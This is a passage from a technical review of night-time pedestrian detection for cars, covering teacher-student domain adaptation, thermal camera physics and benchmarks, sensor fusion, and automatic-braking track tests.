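In the plain version of the method, a missing label still affects training, because a detector learns from every region it examines and a region that overlaps no labelled box counts as background. The student's loss for a region is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the target class. Suppose the student, like the teacher, gives an unlabelled pedestrian's region a probability of 0.35 for "person" and 0.65 for background. The loss is then $-\log 0.65$, or 0.43, and the student lowers it by making "person" less likely. With a correct label, the loss would be $-\log 0.35$, or 1.05, and training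 would make "person" more likely.

After many such images, the student may give the pedestrian in the dark coat a score of only 0.2. The teacher follows the student, so its score for her falls further below the threshold. A pedestrian under a street lamp scores 0.9 and becomes a pseudo-label each time, so the student learns to recognize people at night only when they are under lamps. An initial threshold of 0.3 would have made the pedestrian in the dark coat a pseudo-label too, but it would also have admitted every gap in a hedge that scores 0.35.

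The loop can also amplify false detections. If the teacher labels a wet reflection "car" with 0.85 confidence, the student learns that such reflections are cars, and the teacher's confidence in them rises. Kennerley and colleagues' example images show many small false boxes of this sort, so amplified false detections may matter as much as the missed pedestrians.

In their measurements, the loop caused the plain teacher-student method to decline sharply after an initial improvement. It ended at an AP of 0.317 on BDD100K at night, compared with 0.411 for the detector with no adaptation. Three published variants also scored below 0.411. The best of them, Adaptive Teacher, reached 0.385, and its AP for pedestrians was 0.423, compared with 0.500 without adaptation.

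### What 2PCNet changes

2PCNet replaces the hard "background" label with the teacher's full set of probabilities. The teacher first finds its confident boxes as before, and the student adds them to the regions it has proposed itself. Both networks then classify all of these regions, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \alpha\,\text{KL}(C_{\text{student}}, C_{\text{teacher}}).$$

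The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight $\alpha$ is the teacher's highest confidence for the region, so uncertain regions contribute less to the loss. For the pedestrian in the dark coat, the student's target is now 0.35 instead of 0. The loss doesn't raise her score, but it stops the method from training the student to ignore her, as long as the student proposes her region.

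Two additions, NightAug and student-scaling, are meant to do that. NightAug adds random darkness, noise, blur and glare to labelled day images, whose labels stay correct however dark the result. It leaves random patches unchanged to imitate uneven lighting. Student-scaling shrinks the student's night images to half size at first, while the teacher gets them at full size. This lets the student train on nearby pedestrians, which have reliable pseudo-labels, at the size of distant ones. These shrunken pedestrians are easier to detect than truly distant ones, because shrinking an image averages out its noise and the headlamps lit the nearby pedestrians better.

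| Version, BDD100K at night | AP | AP, small objects |
|---|---|---|
| Plain teacher-student | 0.317 | 0.048 |
| With matched probabilities | 0.452 | 0.082 |
| With NightAug | 0.458 | 0.086 |
| With student-scaling (full 2PCNet) | 0.464 | 0.091 |

The first column apparently uses the 50% overlap threshold and the second an average over stricter ones. Breaking the loop accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The full version slightly beat the same detector trained on labelled night images, which scored 0.462. It also did better on pedestrians (0.544 against 0.521) but was well behind on riders (0.308 against 0.350). On AP averaged over several overlap thresholds, it scored 0.235, against 0.239 for the labelled-night detector. Human-drawn boxes probably still help a detector place its own more precisely, and 2PCNet does not use the positions of the pseudo-labelled boxes in its loss.

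### From day through twilight to night

The curriculum method avoids using a day-trained network to label the darkest images. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* presents MGCDA, the later version of this method. Its unlabelled training images were recorded by driving the same routes in Zurich by day (3,041 images), at twilight (2,920) and at night (2,416).

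1. A segmenter trained on labelled Cityscapes images labels the real day images from Zurich.
2. A second model trains on these and on Cityscapes images that CycleGAN has restyled as twilight, which keep their human labels.
3. The second model labels the real twilight images, and daytime views of the same places help to correct its mistakes.
4. The final model trains on the corrected twilight images and on Cityscapes images restyled as night.

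The real night images serve only to show CycleGAN what night looks like, so no model ever learns from its own guesses about them.

To correct a twilight image, the software finds the nearest daytime image by GPS and segments it. It then estimates how the camera moved between the two and shifts the daytime result to fit. For 1,852 of the 2,920 pairs, it found too few matching points to estimate the movement and used a cruder alignment based on colour edges. Finally it combines the two predictions for each pixel. If $p_z$ and $p_1$ are the class probabilities from the twilight and daytime images, and $c_z$ and $c_1$ are the highest probability in each, the result is

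$$\hat{p} = \frac{c_z\,p_z + \alpha\,c_1\,p_1}{c_z + \alpha\,c_1}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is normally 0.6. Suppose the twilight model gives a dark patch 0.4 for building and 0.3 for sky, while the daytime view gives 0.05 and 0.9. The combined values are 0.20 for building and 0.64 for sky, so the patch is now correctly labeled as sky.

People and cars move between the two drives, so $\alpha$ drops to 0.3 where one prediction shows a movable object and the other gives it a score of 0.2 or less. A pedestrian can still be mislabeled. If the twilight model gives her 0.5 for person and 0.3 for road, and the empty daytime street gives 0.02 and 0.9, the combined scores are 0.33 for person and 0.51 for road, so the pseudo-label marks her as road. With a twilight person score of 0.7, she would have been labeled correctly. On average, the method still improved results for people. Its first version,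 GCMA, reached an IoU of 0.535 for them on Dark Zurich, compared with 0.433 for an earlier twilight method.

The next table shows how RefineNet's mIoU on Dark Zurich rose as the team added each part.

| Training | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Labelled day images only | 0.285 |
| Direct adaptation to night | 0.336 |
| With twilight images, in mixed order | 0.340 |
| With twilight before night | 0.382 |
| With daytime views, aligned by colour edges | 0.403 |
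| With daytime views, aligned by depth and camera movement (MGCDA) | 0.425 |

Twilight images added almost nothing to the score when the training order was mixed, but 0.046 when they came first. Training on the restyled Cityscapes images, with no curriculum or real images, had already reached 0.402. Good translation could therefore provide most of MGCDA's gain, and the repeated drives added 0.023. These drives can also help on the road, since letting the car consult stored daytime views during the test raised the score from 0.425 to 0.441.

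### How close adaptation comes to night labels

The table uses the share defined at the start of this section. The detection rows use Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, and the segmentation rows use ACDC's night images.

| Method | Score | Day labels | Adapted | Night labels | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2PCNet | AP, apparently at 50% overlap | 0.411 | 0.464 | 0.462 | 104% |
| 2PCNet | AP, several overlaps | 0.221 | 0.235 | 0.239 | 78% |
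| Translation with penalties for invented objects | AP, several overlaps | 0.138 | 0.174 | 0.179 | 89% |
| GCMA, RefineNet | mIoU | 0.290 | 0.429 | 0.522 | 60% |
| MGCDA, RefineNet | mIoU | 0.290 | 0.408 | 0.522 | 51% |
| FDA, DeepLabv2 | mIoU | 0.301 | 0.371 | 0.454 | 46% |

Detectors seem to recover more of the gap than segmenters, but their gap is smaller, and the result in the third row depends on night boxes. GCMA and MGCDA were also at a disadvantage because they adapted to Dark Zurich, while the labelled-night models trained on ACDC itself. However, RefineNet's labelled-night score rises to 0.555 if it also trains on ACDC's fog, rain and snow images, which reduces GCMA's share of the gap recovered to 52%.

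Newer detection work targets the cause of the feedback loop. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) generates its pseudo-labels with a detector built on DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images. This labeller trains on the day labels and then stays fixed, so the student's errors can't spread to it. On BDD100K's clear-weather images, the method beat Adaptive Teacher at night by 9.2 percentage points of AP. The gain is large, but Adaptive Teacher was 2.6 points worse than no adaptation in the comparison by Kennerley and colleagues, so some of the gain may only reverse that loss. A fixed labeller won't get worse during the student's training, but it can still miss a pedestrian in a dark coat.

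For segmentation, *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) and *Ultra* (2026) share the best recent result on Dark Zurich's validation set, an mIoU of 0.528. Both build on HRDA, a teacher-student method for high-resolution images. The validation set has only 50 images, and the result can't be compared directly with MGCDA's 0.425, which comes from a different set of 151. A direct comparison is possible on Nighttime Driving, another set of 50 images, where MGCDA scored 0.494 and the self-paced method 0.593, though part of the increase comes from a stronger network.

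Dark Zurich has no labelled night images for training, so these results can't be compared directly with those of a model trained on such labels. The closest comparison is HRNet's score of 0.653 on a different set of night images, after training on all of ACDC's labels. Labels do not guarantee a score that high, since *LiDSeg* (2026) also trained on ACDC's labels and reached only 0.549 to 0.560 at night, its worst condition.

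### Adaptation or more labels

Training on a fairly small number of labelled images can match unsupervised adaptation on average. Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv2 on 100, 200 and all 1,600 of ACDC's labelled training images and compared the results with FDA, the best of eight unsupervised adaptation methods. The table gives scores for night, fog, rain and snow combined.

| Training | mIoU | Sky | Pavement | Person | Rider |
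|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day labels only | 0.380 | 0.442 | 0.262 | 0.431 | 0.221 |
| FDA, no ACDC labels | 0.457 | 0.547 | 0.347 | 0.470 | 0.285 |
| 100 labelled images | 0.471 | 0.877 | 0.548 | 0.425 | 0.165 |
| 200 labelled images | 0.493 | 0.902 | 0.550 | 0.454 | 0.191 |
| 1,600 labelled images | 0.553 | 0.925 | 0.623 | 0.511 | 0.265 |

Labelling 100 images at 3.3 hours each takes about 330 hours, or two months of one person's work, and training on them gives a higher mIoU than FDA. But the advantage comes from sky, pavement and other large areas. FDA did better on people than training on 200 labelled images, and better on riders than training on all 1,600. This is probably because a hundred street scenes contain plenty of sky but few cyclists, while FDA trains on every person in the Cityscapes training set. A carmaker that mainly wants to detect people should therefore label images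 that contain them, especially the poorly lit people a teacher model would leave out.

Adaptation still requires some night labels. The plain teacher-student method got better before it got worse, and developers can only tell when to stop by using a labelled night test set. They need the same test set to find out whether a translator has helped or done harm, as half of those tested on BDD100K did. Since some labelling is unavoidable, it makes sense to adapt with all the unlabelled images and spend the labelling budget on testing and on the cases where pseudo-labels fail.

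### New cities, cameras and unlit roads

MGCDA best shows how adaptation carries over, because it tests one model, adapted only to images of Zurich, on several sets of night images.

| Night test set | Images | Day labels only | MGCDA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Zurich, a separate route | 151 | 0.285 | 0.425 | 0.140 |
| ACDC, Swiss roads, same camera model | 500 | 0.290 | 0.408 | 0.118 |
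| Nighttime Driving, coarse labels | 50 | 0.315 | 0.494 | 0.179 |
| BDD100K, American dashcams | 87 | 0.266 | 0.349 | 0.083 |

On 87 images from a new country and new cameras, the gain was about 60% of the gain on Dark Zurich, which is encouraging but based on few images. The three adversarial methods that the team adapted to Zurich lost their gain on BDD100K and scored slightly below the unadapted segmenter. Small differences between methods do not carry over either. MGCDA beat GCMA by 0.005 on Dark Zurich but trailed it by 0.021 on ACDC.

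A carmaker can avoid relying on such transfer by recording unlabelled images with the new camera and adapting the model again. *Fieldable Low-Light Multi-Task Perception via Foundation-Model-Assisted Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes this for a special low-light camera, with Cityscapes as the labelled source and 1,000 unlabelled frames as the target. Labelling that many frames pixel by pixel would take around 3,300 hours at ACDC's rate. The recordings include headlight glare and scenes with most street lamps off, but they come from a campus and its surroundings, and people filmed some of them on foot.

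Adaptation remains weakest on unlit roads. BDD100K's night pedestrians are mostly on busy city streets, and none of the scores above are broken down by lit and unlit roads. Unlabelled frames from dark country roads are easy to collect, but a teacher model's confidence is lowest there, so its pseudo-labels will include oncoming headlamps but miss most of the people beside them.

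## Thermal cameras and other sensors for darkness

When a pedestrian in a dark coat reflects almost no light to an ordinary camera, more training of the perception software can't help, but a thermal camera can still record her. It measures the long-wave infrared radiation (wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres) that her body and clothes emit. It therefore needs no lamps, and an oncoming headlamp appears only as another warm object. But the image has no colour and relatively few pixels, and the pedestrian is visible only if her temperature differs from that of the background.

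### From body heat to an image

Everything above absolute zero radiates heat, even a guardrail in winter, according to CORDIS's *Low cost thermal imaging supports safe automated mobility*, an article from the EU's research information service. A surface with an absolute temperature $T$ emits

$$M = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

watts per square metre. The constant $\sigma$ is $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$, and the emissivity $\varepsilon$ is the share of the theoretical maximum that the surface emits. Cloth, skin, asphalt and leaves have emissivities of about 0.9 or more, while polished metal can be below 0.1.

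Suppose the outside of the coat is at 15 °C (288 K) and the hedge behind it is at 10 °C (283 K), both with an emissivity of 0.95. The coat emits 371 W/m² and the hedge about 345. A little over a third of the coat's emission is in the band the camera records, but that is still over 20,000 times the power of the low-beam light the coat would reflect at 25 m. The hedge emits almost as much as the coat, so the camera has to measure a 7% difference on top of a large, steady signal, some of which comes from its own lens and housing.

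Thermal cameras for cars use an uncooled sensor called a microbolometer. Each pixel is a tiny plate that stands on thin legs above the chip. Infrared radiation warms the plate, which changes its electrical resistance, and a circuit measures the change. When the scene gets 1 °C warmer, the plate warms by only about a hundredth of a degree.

The noise-equivalent temperature difference (NETD) is the change in scene temperature that alters a sensor's reading by as much as its random error does. Teledyne FLIR's *High Performance, Automotive-Qualified Thermal Camera* (2026), the datasheet for its Tura car camera, gives an NETD of 0.04 °C with an f/1 lens. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026, *Descriptor*) recorded a thermal driving dataset with f/1.2 lenses, whose narrower openings let in less radiation. With one of those lenses, the Tura's sensor would have an NETD of about 0.058 °C.

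The 5 °C difference between coat and hedge is then about 61 times the random error of the difference between two pixels. For the ordinary camera in the earlier example, that ratio was 0.8 at 30 m. At 100 m, the pedestrian covers fewer pixels, but the thermal ratio drops only slightly, from loss to the air, because her radiation doesn't depend on the car's headlamps.

Thermal cameras also have motion blur. A microbolometer plate typically takes around 10 ms to complete most of its response to a change in the scene. In a car turning at 20° a second, the image from a Tura thermal camera with a 42° lens moves about 3 pixels in that time, which is most of the width of a pedestrian 100 m away, who is only 4 pixels wide.

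### How many pixels a person covers

Tura's sensor has 640 by 512 pixels, and buyers can choose a lens with a horizontal field of view of 24°, 42° or 70°. For a field of view $\theta$, the focal length in pixels is

$$f = \frac{320}{\tan(\theta/2)},$$

which gives 1,505, 834 and 457 pixels for the three lenses. A person of height $H$ at distance $d$ is $fH/d$ pixels tall. The table assumes a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide near the centre of the image, and ignores lens distortion.

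| | 24° lens | 42° lens | 70° lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height at 50 m (total pixels) | 51 (770) | 28 (240) | 16 (71) |
| Height at 100 m (total pixels) | 26 (190) | 14 (59) | 8 (18) |
| Height at 200 m (total pixels) | 13 (48) | 7 (15) | 4 (4) |
| Width of the view at 10 m | 4.3 m | 7.7 m | 14 m |

The last row shows the drawback of longer range. A car with only the 24° lens could track a pedestrian from far away, but it would miss someone who steps out from between parked cars a few metres ahead and to the side.

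Arbez and colleagues did the same calculation for their cameras. At 50 m, a pedestrian 1.75 m tall covers 29 pixels of height with a 42° lens and 41 with a 30° lens. They chose 50 m because automatic braking needs that distance to stop a car from 100 km/h if it reacts almost instantly. With the half-second delay and firm braking assumed earlier, the car needs 69 m. At that distance, a person 1.7 m tall covers about 20 pixels of height with the 42° lens.

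Public benchmarks offer limited guidance on such small figures. Arbez and colleagues excluded everything under 10 pixels tall from their test labels, and a person is that small beyond 142 m with the 42° lens. *Strip-Fusion* (2026), which tests a pedestrian detector on two older datasets, counts everyone under 45 pixels as "far". With the 42° lens, that would include anyone more than 31 m away, and ordinary low beams reach well beyond that distance.

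### Day and night scores

KAIST, a Korean dataset of about 95,000 pairs of colour and thermal images recorded from a car, is the usual benchmark for detecting pedestrians with both kinds of image. *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023) used it to compare versions of a detector that took colour images, thermal images or both. The colour version did better than the thermal one by day and worse at night, and the version using both did best at both times. *Improving Multispectral Pedestrian Detection by Addressing Modality Imbalance Problems* (2020) explains that colour images show texture, skin and hair, which help by day, while thermal images give clearer outlines in the dark.

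*Causal Mode Multiplexer* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024) gives separate day and night results for five detectors that combine visible and thermal images. The table shows their average miss rates on KAIST and CVC-14, a smaller driving dataset whose visible images are greyscale.

| Combined detector | KAIST, day | KAIST, night | CVC-14, day | CVC-14, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway Fusion | 14.2% | 10.3% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
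| CFT | 14.0% | 7.1% | 18.8% | 25.3% |
| MBNet | 9.6% | 8.3% | 24.7% | 13.5% |
| Uncertainty-guided | 10.1% | 5.1% | 23.9% | 11.1% |
| Causal Mode Multiplexer | 9.6% | 5.9% | 27.8% | 7.7% |

In nine of the ten comparisons, the combined detector missed fewer people at night than by day, the reverse of what happens with ordinary cameras. Cooler surroundings at night probably make people stand out more. But the day and night images show different streets and crowds, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

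Thermal images also give better results than colour images on newer driving data, but by a smaller margin than one popular result suggests. Arbez and colleagues trained YOLOv8n, a small detector, to find people in either thermal or colour images. They used five datasets, including their own LYNRED-MDS, which has 4,000 image pairs from around Grenoble. The first two score columns give AP50 after training on the same dataset as the test, and the last two after training on four datasets together.

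| Test images | Thermal, own training set | Colour, own training set | Thermal, four sets | Colour, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVIP, surveillance cameras | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| FLIR Aligned, driving | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| M3FD, partly driving | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| LYNRED-MDS, driving | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| FLIR ADAS, driving, not among the four | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

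LLVIP consists mostly of night or low-light scenes, on which the thermal detector scored 0.96 and the colour detector 0.54. The colour score rose to 0.97 on the same test images once the detector had trained on more data, so the gap does not prove that colour cameras fail in the dark. The colour images contained enough information to find nearly everyone, but the first detector had not learned to use it. LLVIP's fixed cameras also film people at a fairly constant distance, and a thermal detector trained on LLVIP scored only 0.18 on the Grenoble images.

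On the other four datasets, thermal images still scored 0.09 to 0.17 higher than colour images, however the detector was trained. These scores combine day and night. They may also overstate the colour camera's performance, at least on the Grenoble images, because annotators labelled each kind of image separately and marked only the people they could see in it. A pedestrian who was invisible in colour therefore doesn't count as a miss for the colour camera. Lynred, which makes thermal sensors, funded the work and employs two of the five authors, though anyone can repeat the tests with the published code.

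### When body heat does not stand out

On a warm evening, asphalt that has been in the sun all day cools past the temperature of a pedestrian's clothes. Suppose her clothes are at 30 °C and the road is still at 30.5 °C. The sensor can easily measure this difference, which is almost nine times its NETD. But shaded patches and manhole covers differ from the rest of the road by more than that, so her outline is no more distinct than the pattern of the surface. If the camera also spreads a 60 °C range evenly over 256 levels, each level covers 0.23 °C and she differs from the road by only about two levels.

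Thermal images lose contrast in warm scenes, so the Grenoble dataset covers air temperatures from 3.7 to 30 °C. It also includes 16-bit images, which avoid the coarse intensity steps of lower bit depths. Arbez and colleagues show how contrast fades in warm scenes but don't report a separate detection score for those scenes.

Clothing matters too. Thick insulation keeps the outside of a coat close to the temperature of the air, and rain cools it further. The face, hands and lower legs usually stay warmer, but at 100 m a face covers only a pixel or two on the 42° lens. Shiny, low-emissivity fabric hides heat in a different way, because a surface that emits little reflects its surroundings instead. Its apparent temperature is roughly

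$$T_{\text{apparent}} \approx \varepsilon T + (1 - \varepsilon)\,T_{\text{surroundings}}.$$

In surroundings at 5 °C, a 25 °C jacket with an emissivity of 0.1 would appear to a thermal camera to be at 7 °C. Ordinary cloth at the same temperature, with an emissivity of 0.95, would appear to be at 24 °C.

Ordinary glass blocks long-wave infrared, so a thermal camera can't detect someone behind the glass of a bus shelter. It also can't work from behind the windscreen, where the wipers would keep its view clear, so it sits outside, exposed to dirt and ice. The Tura thermal camera has a heated window that uses up to 2 W.

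Microbolometers have to be recalibrated because each pixel drifts as the camera's temperature changes. Many designs briefly close a shutter and use its uniform surface as a reference, but the picture freezes while the shutter is closed. If the freeze lasts half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 m without a new thermal image. Tura avoids this pause because it has no shutter. It relies instead on a factory calibration for every pixel and on software that removes the remaining pattern while the camera runs. The software has to distinguish drift from real heat in the scene.

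Heat in the scene can also mislead a thermal camera's processing. In *The Heat Is On*, a paper for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues tested three thermal cameras used in autonomous systems. Naturally present or deliberately placed heat sources could make detectors miss pedestrians or report obstacles that weren't there. The effect also appeared in driving tests and in detectors that combined thermal and visible images. The researchers developed changes to the processing that detect and suppress the resulting false patterns. The University of Florida (2026), where two of them work, describes the weaknesses as previously unknown.

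### Combining two cameras

A combined detector has to decide how far to trust each image. For two independent measurements of the same quantity, with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the most accurate average gives the first a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}.$$

Imandi and colleagues use this rule to justify combining an ordinary camera with an event camera, and it applies equally to a thermal camera. If the visible image's error is four times as large as the thermal image's, its weight should be 1/17, or about 0.06. A network isn't given these errors, so it has to learn the weights from its training images, which can lead it to the wrong weights.

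Kim and colleagues found no daytime scenes in the KAIST, CVC-14 or FLIR datasets in which something blocked a pedestrian's body heat. A network trained on these datasets can learn that a shape without heat is never a person. To test this, the team photographed eight volunteers from up to 15 m away. They took 737 images through a window, which blocks body heat, and 263 with some of the volunteers wearing firefighting gear or other heat-blocking clothes. The people were plainly visible in colour, but four detectors that combine colour and thermal images, all trained on KAIST, scored an average precision (AP) of only 0.04 to 0.37.

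These were staged daytime scenes, so the scores don't predict failure rates on the road. The mistake could still matter at a crash site, where firefighters wear insulating clothes with reflective strips that shine in headlamps. A detector that has learned to rely on heat might ignore the strips.

Kim and colleagues' remedy adds two small networks, one using only the colour image and the other only the thermal image. If their outputs agree, the detector uses its combined score as usual. If they disagree, it subtracts the part of the score that comes directly from the thermal image and uses the rest, which comes from the two images together. The detector is also trained with this rule. The remedy raised the AP on the staged images from 0.22 to 0.70.

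At night, the remedy slightly raised the miss rate on KAIST, from 5.1% to 5.9%. A cruder version, which trained the detector normally and always subtracted the thermal part afterwards, had a miss rate of 27.7%. The bias toward heat is hard to train away because relying on heat is usually right in the dark. *MSCoTDet* (2024) addresses the same bias with a language model, which can infer from a description of the scene that heavy clothing may be hiding a person's heat.

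The images from the thermal and ordinary cameras must also be aligned. Suppose the ordinary camera is behind the windscreen, 1.3 m above the road, and the thermal camera is in the grille at 0.6 m. If software aligns their images for distant objects, a nearer pedestrian who is 1.7 m tall appears in the two images with a vertical offset equivalent to 0.7 m, or 41% of her height, whatever her distance. A box drawn around her in one image would have an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.42 with her true box in the other. Software can correct the offset using her distance, measured by radar for example.

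Research datasets mostly avoid this difficulty. Arbez and colleagues mounted their cameras close together on the roof, aligned them for objects 10 m or more away, and triggered them simultaneously. If the two cameras fired 15 ms apart in the turning car, the thermal image would shift by about 4 pixels, the width of a pedestrian at 100 m. CVC-14's images, however, are misaligned, which may be one reason the detectors above did worse on it than on KAIST.

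### Braking tests and products

The evidence on automatic braking comes from tests in which a maker of thermal cameras took part. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* summarises tests, based on the US braking rule, that the research firm VSI Labs carried out with the company in 2024. According to the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International, VSI fitted a Ford Fusion Hybrid with a thermal camera, a high-definition radar and an ordinary camera. The Ford passed every test by day and at night, while three 2024 production cars without thermal cameras each failed at least two night scenarios.

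The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thermal camera. The research car also had different radar, software and brakes, and VSI didn't report a run with the thermal camera switched off. The mannequin had to be heated for a fair test, but how easy it is to detect depends on its temperature contrast with the road. There is also some doubt about the daytime results, because one copy of the summary lists all the production cars as passing, while another from Teledyne FLIR lists only one. The company's conclusion that thermal cameras are "essential for effective nighttime pedestrian detection" goes too far, since a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid without one had already passed all of the US road-safety agency's own tests.

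VSI's earlier tests are no more independent. AutoVision News' *Examination of Pedestrian Detection Systems* reports that FLIR hired the firm in 2020 to compare a similar research system with four 2019 cars.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre comes closer. *On the Assessment of Thermal Cameras and Their Safety Implications* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) measured how well thermal cameras detect pedestrians, compared them with a passenger car's visible-light cameras, and simulated the effect on safety. The results suggest a potentially significant benefit on rural roads if the sensor's resolution is high enough, which is consistent with the pixel counts above. However, three of the seven authors work for Lynred, and the simulated benefit still needs to be tested on real cars.

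For most of their history in cars, thermal cameras have only helped the driver. The 2000 Cadillac DeVille projected a thermal image onto the windscreen. Honda added pedestrian warnings in 2004, and BMW and Audi later sold similar systems. Teledyne FLIR claims to have made more than a million automotive modules for such systems over twenty years, according to Vision Systems Design's *Teledyne FLIR OEM Debuts Tura™ Automotive-Qualified Thermal Camera at CES*. The French supplier Valeo plans to use the company's technology for automatic braking at night as well. FenderBender's *Teledyne FLIR OEM Launches New Thermal Longwave Infared Camera at CES* repeats the company's claim that its cameras are in fully driverless vehicles, but doesn't name any.

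Teledyne FLIR (2026) launched Tura in January as the first long-wave infrared camera to meet ASIL B, the second-lowest of four levels in the car industry's functional-safety standard. The standard covers hardware and software faults, not whether a working camera will detect a pedestrian. On its product page, *Tura*, the company lists all versions as in production and claims perception "far beyond headlights in complete darkness", without giving a distance.

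According to the company's test summary, thermal range is several times the reach of headlights. Three times the 62 m low-beam reach of the Subaru Solterra mentioned earlier is 186 m. At that distance, a person is 14 pixels tall with the 24° lens and fewer than 8 with the 42° lens. The sensor can detect the person's warmth, but the range claim doesn't show whether software can reliably tell a person from a deer or a warm post.

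### Near-infrared lamps, event cameras, lidar and radar

Other sensors compensate for darkness in different ways, and most of their weaknesses don't overlap with those of a thermal camera.

| Sensor | What it adds in darkness | What it cannot see, or sees poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | People and animals by their own heat, beyond the headlamps | Colour, lettering, most lane paint, anything behind glass, people at the background's temperature |
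| Near-infrared lamp and camera | A detailed picture well beyond the low beam, without dazzling people | True colour, and anything that its lamp does not reach |
| Event camera | Moving edges, with little blur and a wide brightness range | Anything whose brightness in the image stays constant |
| Lidar | Distance and shape, from its own laser pulses | Colour, lettering, which lamps are lit, and fine shape at long range |
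| Radar | Distance and speed, from its own radio waves | Fine shape, colour, lettering, and people close to larger reflectors |

Near-infrared systems light the road with a lamp that emits just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. An ordinary silicon sensor without the usual infrared filter can record the reflection. Toyota sold such a system from 2002 and Mercedes-Benz from 2005. The camera can sit behind the windscreen, and its picture shows kerbs and other cold objects better than a thermal one does. But the reflected light weakens with distance, and near-infrared lamps on oncoming cars can dazzle the camera. Quoted ranges are typically 150 to 200 m, against about 300 m for thermal systems. At 300 m, a person is under 9 pixels tall even with Tura's 24° lens, which may be enough for a bright spot on a driver's display but is very little for a detector.

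An event camera records only changes in brightness. In Imandi and colleagues' tests in less than 1 lux, a detector using events alone found 57% of objects, compared with 50% for one using ordinary images, but more of its detections were false. A detector using both found 66%. When people moved very slowly, the event signal faded and the combined detector did little better than ordinary images alone. Those tests didn't involve driving, where the car's motion shifts the whole scene across the sensor and produces events even from a person standing still. In the driving recordings by Feng and Zhou described earlier, the event-based detector did well even on objects that barely moved in the image. Event cameras are probably weakest at detecting a distant pedestrian straight ahead, whose image hardly moves and grows only slowly.

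Lidar works as well at night as by day, or slightly better without noise from sunlight, but its resolution is coarse. If its beams are 0.1° apart horizontally and 0.2° apart vertically, about 14 of them hit a pedestrian 100 m away. These show that something is on the road and how far away it is, which a car needs to know in order to brake, but they give little evidence of what the object is. A dark coat weakens that evidence further because it reflects little of the laser's light.

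Radar is cheaper and measures speed directly, but an angular resolution of 1° means it can't separate objects by angle if they are less than about 1.7 m apart at 100 m. A pedestrian beside a parked car can merge with the car's much stronger reflection. Radar is therefore most useful together with a sensor that shows shape. In the nuScenes result described earlier, for example, the detector with cameras and radar scored three times as high at night as the one with cameras alone.

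## Testing automatic braking in the dark

Better sensors protect a pedestrian only if the car also brakes in time. To test pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), testers drive a complete car at a dummy on a closed track and record how much it slows before it stops or hits the dummy. The test includes the effects of the car's headlamps, the windscreen in front of its camera, and the confidence threshold its maker chose for braking, nearly all of which image benchmarks leave out. Because AEB is a form of driver assistance, the results are weak evidence about driverless systems.

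### From detection distance to impact speed

Suppose a car travelling at speed $v$ detects a pedestrian at a distance $d$, starts braking after a delay $t$ and slows at a rate $a$. Its speed when it reaches her is

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - vt)},$$

and if the value under the root is negative, the car stops before it gets there. With the half-second delay and the 7 m/s² assumed earlier, a car at 25 mph (40 km/h) has to detect her at 14.5 m to stop in time. If it detects her at 10 m, it sheds 29% of its speed and hits her at about 18 mph. At 5.6 m or less, it hits her at full speed. A benchmark that scores separate images would count her as found in all three cases.

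The low beams that IIHS has tested reach at least 38 m, which is far enough to cover these distances. But at 14.5 m, the cut-off of the European low beam described earlier leaves all but the lowest 55 cm of the pedestrian unlit.

A track test also yields only one outcome per run, and a collision doesn't show whether perception failed or the software braked too late.

### Three cars and four outfits

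IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports an experiment with three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. An adult-sized dummy crossed the track at right angles while the car approached at 25 mph. The dummy wore a black sweatshirt and trousers, the same clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a reflective jacket over black trousers, or a white sweatshirt and trousers. The researchers lit the crosswalk at 10 lux, at the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends, or not at all. The cars used low beams, except in some extra runs with high beams and no crosswalk lighting.

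The table gives the average share of its speed that each car shed before reaching the dummy.

| Car and added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | not tested |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | not tested |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
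| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | not tested |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | not tested |
| Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forester, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | not tested |
| Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%, but the Forester hit it only once. All three cars faced the same dummy at the same speed under the same added light, so darkness alone can't explain the collisions. The Forester's system, on sale in 2023, could handle these conditions, at least at 25 mph.

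High beams helped both of the weaker cars with the black dummy. This fits the cut-off explanation, because high beams light the whole figure. But both cars still hit the dummy at a good part of their original speed on average.

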